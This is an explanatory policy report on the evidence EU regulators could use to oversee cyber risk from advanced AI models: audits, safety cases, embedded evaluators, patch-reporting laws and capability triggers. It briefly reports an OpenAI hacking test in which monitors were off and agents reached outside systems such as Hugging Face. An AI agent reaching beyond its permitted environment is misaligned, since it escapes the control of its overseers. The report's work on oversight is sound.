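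Finance is closely supervised, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that no public source has complete figures on AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms, or on how many led to data breaches. Searches of a public database of AI incidents found one clear match in one period and two in another. For comparison, Verizon's annual report on data breaches recorded 1,300 confirmed breaches at financial firms of all sizes, and attributed 50 of them to large organisations. These sources don't show whether AI played a part in three of the breaches or in most of them.

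Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in how many people work in fraud operations. These signs could appear before total losses change. They would show that criminals use AI, but not how much more it helps them achieve.

### Security audits

Keeping a model inside the company is the only option that Anterola and colleagues found clearly acceptable for the most advanced models. That conclusion depends on security. Suppose a developer keeps such a model private, but there is a 2% chance each year that a thief copies and publishes the weights. If publication did as much damage as public access, the expected loss would be about $1.4 billion a year (0.02 × $67.9 billion), above the $1 billion line. A thief who kept the model secret would probably do less damage. Regulators still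 need evidence of how well the weights are protected, even when a model is for internal use only.

Auditors can examine who has access to the weights, try to break in, and check whether test environments can contain the models being tested. Their findings usually stay confidential because publishing them would help thieves. An audit is also limited to what the company lets auditors inspect and what they find during the audit. Auditors who looked only at how OpenAI stored its weights would not have discovered that the company's monitors were off during the July hacking tests.

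### Safety cases

A safety case puts such pieces of evidence into one argument. It starts with a main claim, divides it into narrower claims, and gives the evidence for each one. For the imaginary model Heron, Alder's main claim could be that a public release adds no unacceptable cyber risk in the EU. Alder might support this with three narrower claims:

- Ordinary users cannot get working exploits from Heron.
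- Alder's staff would notice and ban a criminal group before it did serious damage.
- The attackers described in Alder's security goal could not copy the weights.

A good safety case also states which findings would undermine each claim. If an outside tester got around the filter in ten hours, for example, Alder could no longer rely on the claim about ordinary users. Officials can therefore see which conclusion depends on which evidence, which makes a safety case more useful than test results alone. The Code already requires a detailed justification in the Model Report, though not in this form.

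OpenAI's September proposal would extend safety cases to training, when the public has no access to a model but the model can already cause harm. Under that proposal, OpenAI would have had to argue before the July test that its agents could not reach outside systems, or that staff would quickly notice if they did. The argument about staff would have required working monitors, so a careful reviewer might have found that the monitors were off. But no regulator has to approve such a safety case.

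The developer writes the safety case and chooses the evidence, so the case can end up defending a decision that managers have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible assumed that a type with decades of service was safe. To guard against this, a regulator could appoint an independent team to look for evidence against the developer's claims.

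### Evaluators and witnesses inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that AI companies give independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Embedded evaluators could see decisions that never appear in a test report. In June, for example, OpenAI staff advised that a hacking test could continue after a security alarm. An embedded evaluator might have questioned that advice before the agents reached Hugging Face.

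How much evaluators learn depends on the access they get, and OpenAI's arrangement in November was much narrower than Altman had promised. The company also selects the evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Evaluators at an AI company can warn its managers but cannot stop a training run. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, stations its own inspectors at power plants and can order a shutdown.

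Employees are another source of evidence. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission can interview staff during an investigation and has set up a tool for confidential tips from whistleblowers. Eunews reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, considered his former employers irresponsible but told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. He was concerned that competition pushes teams to skip steps in oversight. His account can help a regulator decide which records to request, but it does not prove that anyone broke a rule.

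### Checking what developers report

Most of these sources rely on what providers declare about themselves, a weakness that the open letter to the European Council addressed in November. In Uuk's summary, the AI Act's most demanding duties also rest on such declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including those about computing power and evaluation results.

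Officials could check the computing power a developer reports against the records of the data centres where it trained its model. They could also repeat a sample of the evaluations. Repeating failed tasks would be more informative than repeating successful ones, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate its model's dangers to a regulator. Alder, for example, reported that Heron solved 23 of 40 hacking tasks. If officials gave the model more time and it solved five of the remaining 17, its result would rise from 57.5% to 70%, and Alder would have to explain why its own testers had missed this.

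The evaluation capacity that the European Commission plans for 2027 could do some of this work. Until then, the AI Office has few people to do it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who helped write the organisation's risk models, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and suggested that it might start with cyber risk.

Access may be a harder problem than staffing. ENISA's negotiations for permission to test Mythos took months, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). The Commission can now demand access to models under the AI Act, but whether that power covers tests before release is disputed. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the European market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando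 Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, complained that it does not cover research and testing. If they are right, a developer could refuse to hand over the records that best show how its model behaves.

### How fast defenders repair flaws

A model that finds flaws does less damage if defenders fix them quickly. Suppose a software maker publishes a fix, and attackers need 20 days to work out from it how to exploit the flaw. A hospital that takes 30 days to install the fix is exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days. The hospital could reduce this to five days, less than before the model existed, by installing the fix within a week.

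Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software and connected devices to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. Regulators could use these reports to see whether attackers are exploiting new flaws faster as models improve. Once the law applies fully, on 11 December 2027, these companies will also have to supply security updates, generally for at least five years.

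Under the NIS2 Directive, organisations in critical sectors must handle vulnerabilities in the software they use and send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one normally within a month. In July, the European Commission was still urging member states to write the directive into national law. It also advised critical organisations to install fixes faster, because it expects AI-powered attacks to become larger and more frequent.

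The Commission considers installing fixes a greater challenge than publishing them. It says AI finds flaws faster than it helps to repair them, which gives attackers an advantage. It cites figures from the security company Black Duck showing that 98% of codebases contain open-source software, and that about 80% of codebases in critical industries have a high-risk or critical vulnerability. The Cyber Resilience Act does not place a manufacturer's duties on volunteers who publish free software without a business behind it. The Commission therefore planned a pilot campaign for late 2026 to match important open-source projects with sponsors who can provide skilled people or AI tools.

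Software makers and victims file the reports under these laws, so AI developers do not control them. The reports go to national authorities and cybersecurity teams, and sometimes to ENISA, but not automatically to the AI Office. If the AI Office could compare them with developers' records of misuse, it might connect an attack on a hospital with a banned account. The reports would also help it judge the timing of a staged release, which makes more sense if defenders can install most of the fixes before the wider public gets the model.

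### Capability triggers or risk estimates?

Supporters of capability triggers can point out that little of this evidence exists before a release. Testers can measure a model's ability while it is still in the laboratory, without guessing how many criminals will use it, and others can repeat the test. If regulators waited for proof of harm, they might wait for years, because cybercrime data are so uncertain that even a large increase could go undetected.

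Anterola and colleagues work on expected harm, but they also propose a capability trigger. It would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model could finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, under fixed conditions. No model had done so before 2026, and the researchers argue that this change justifies the trigger even if their damage estimates are wrong. To avoid acting on one lucky run, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But a single success already meets that condition. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. One lucky run could therefore still activate the trigger, which may be acceptable if the extra safeguards are cheap.

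Two models from April 2026 illustrate the benefit of a shared trigger. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and applied the safeguards its framework required, while Anthropic restricted the stronger Mythos Preview by choice. Under the proposed trigger, both companies would have had to act.

Murray and colleagues argue that a company that measures only capability cannot know how much its safeguards reduce risk, or whether they reduce it enough. Risk estimates also fit the AI Act better than capability scores do, because the Act's duties concern systemic risk and not just capability. A high capability score can support a concern about such a risk, but it does not show who would be harmed or how.

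Errors in the inputs to a risk estimate multiply. If each of the four inputs in the invented example could be wrong by a factor of two, the added loss of €60 million could be anywhere from €3.75 million to €960 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about four. That is still enough for a developer and its critics to reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

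Some companies have set or proposed limits on uplift. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Magic, which develops AI for programming, set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure, and the reason is unknown. Uplift studies can test such limits directly, without an estimate of worldwide damage, but they do not show how many attackers will get past the safeguards.

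Developers also have little incentive to collect data that could make their models look more dangerous. The AI Office could change this by basing its judgement on the upper end of each risk estimate. A company that had measured its safeguards well could then justify a wider release than one that had measured nothing.
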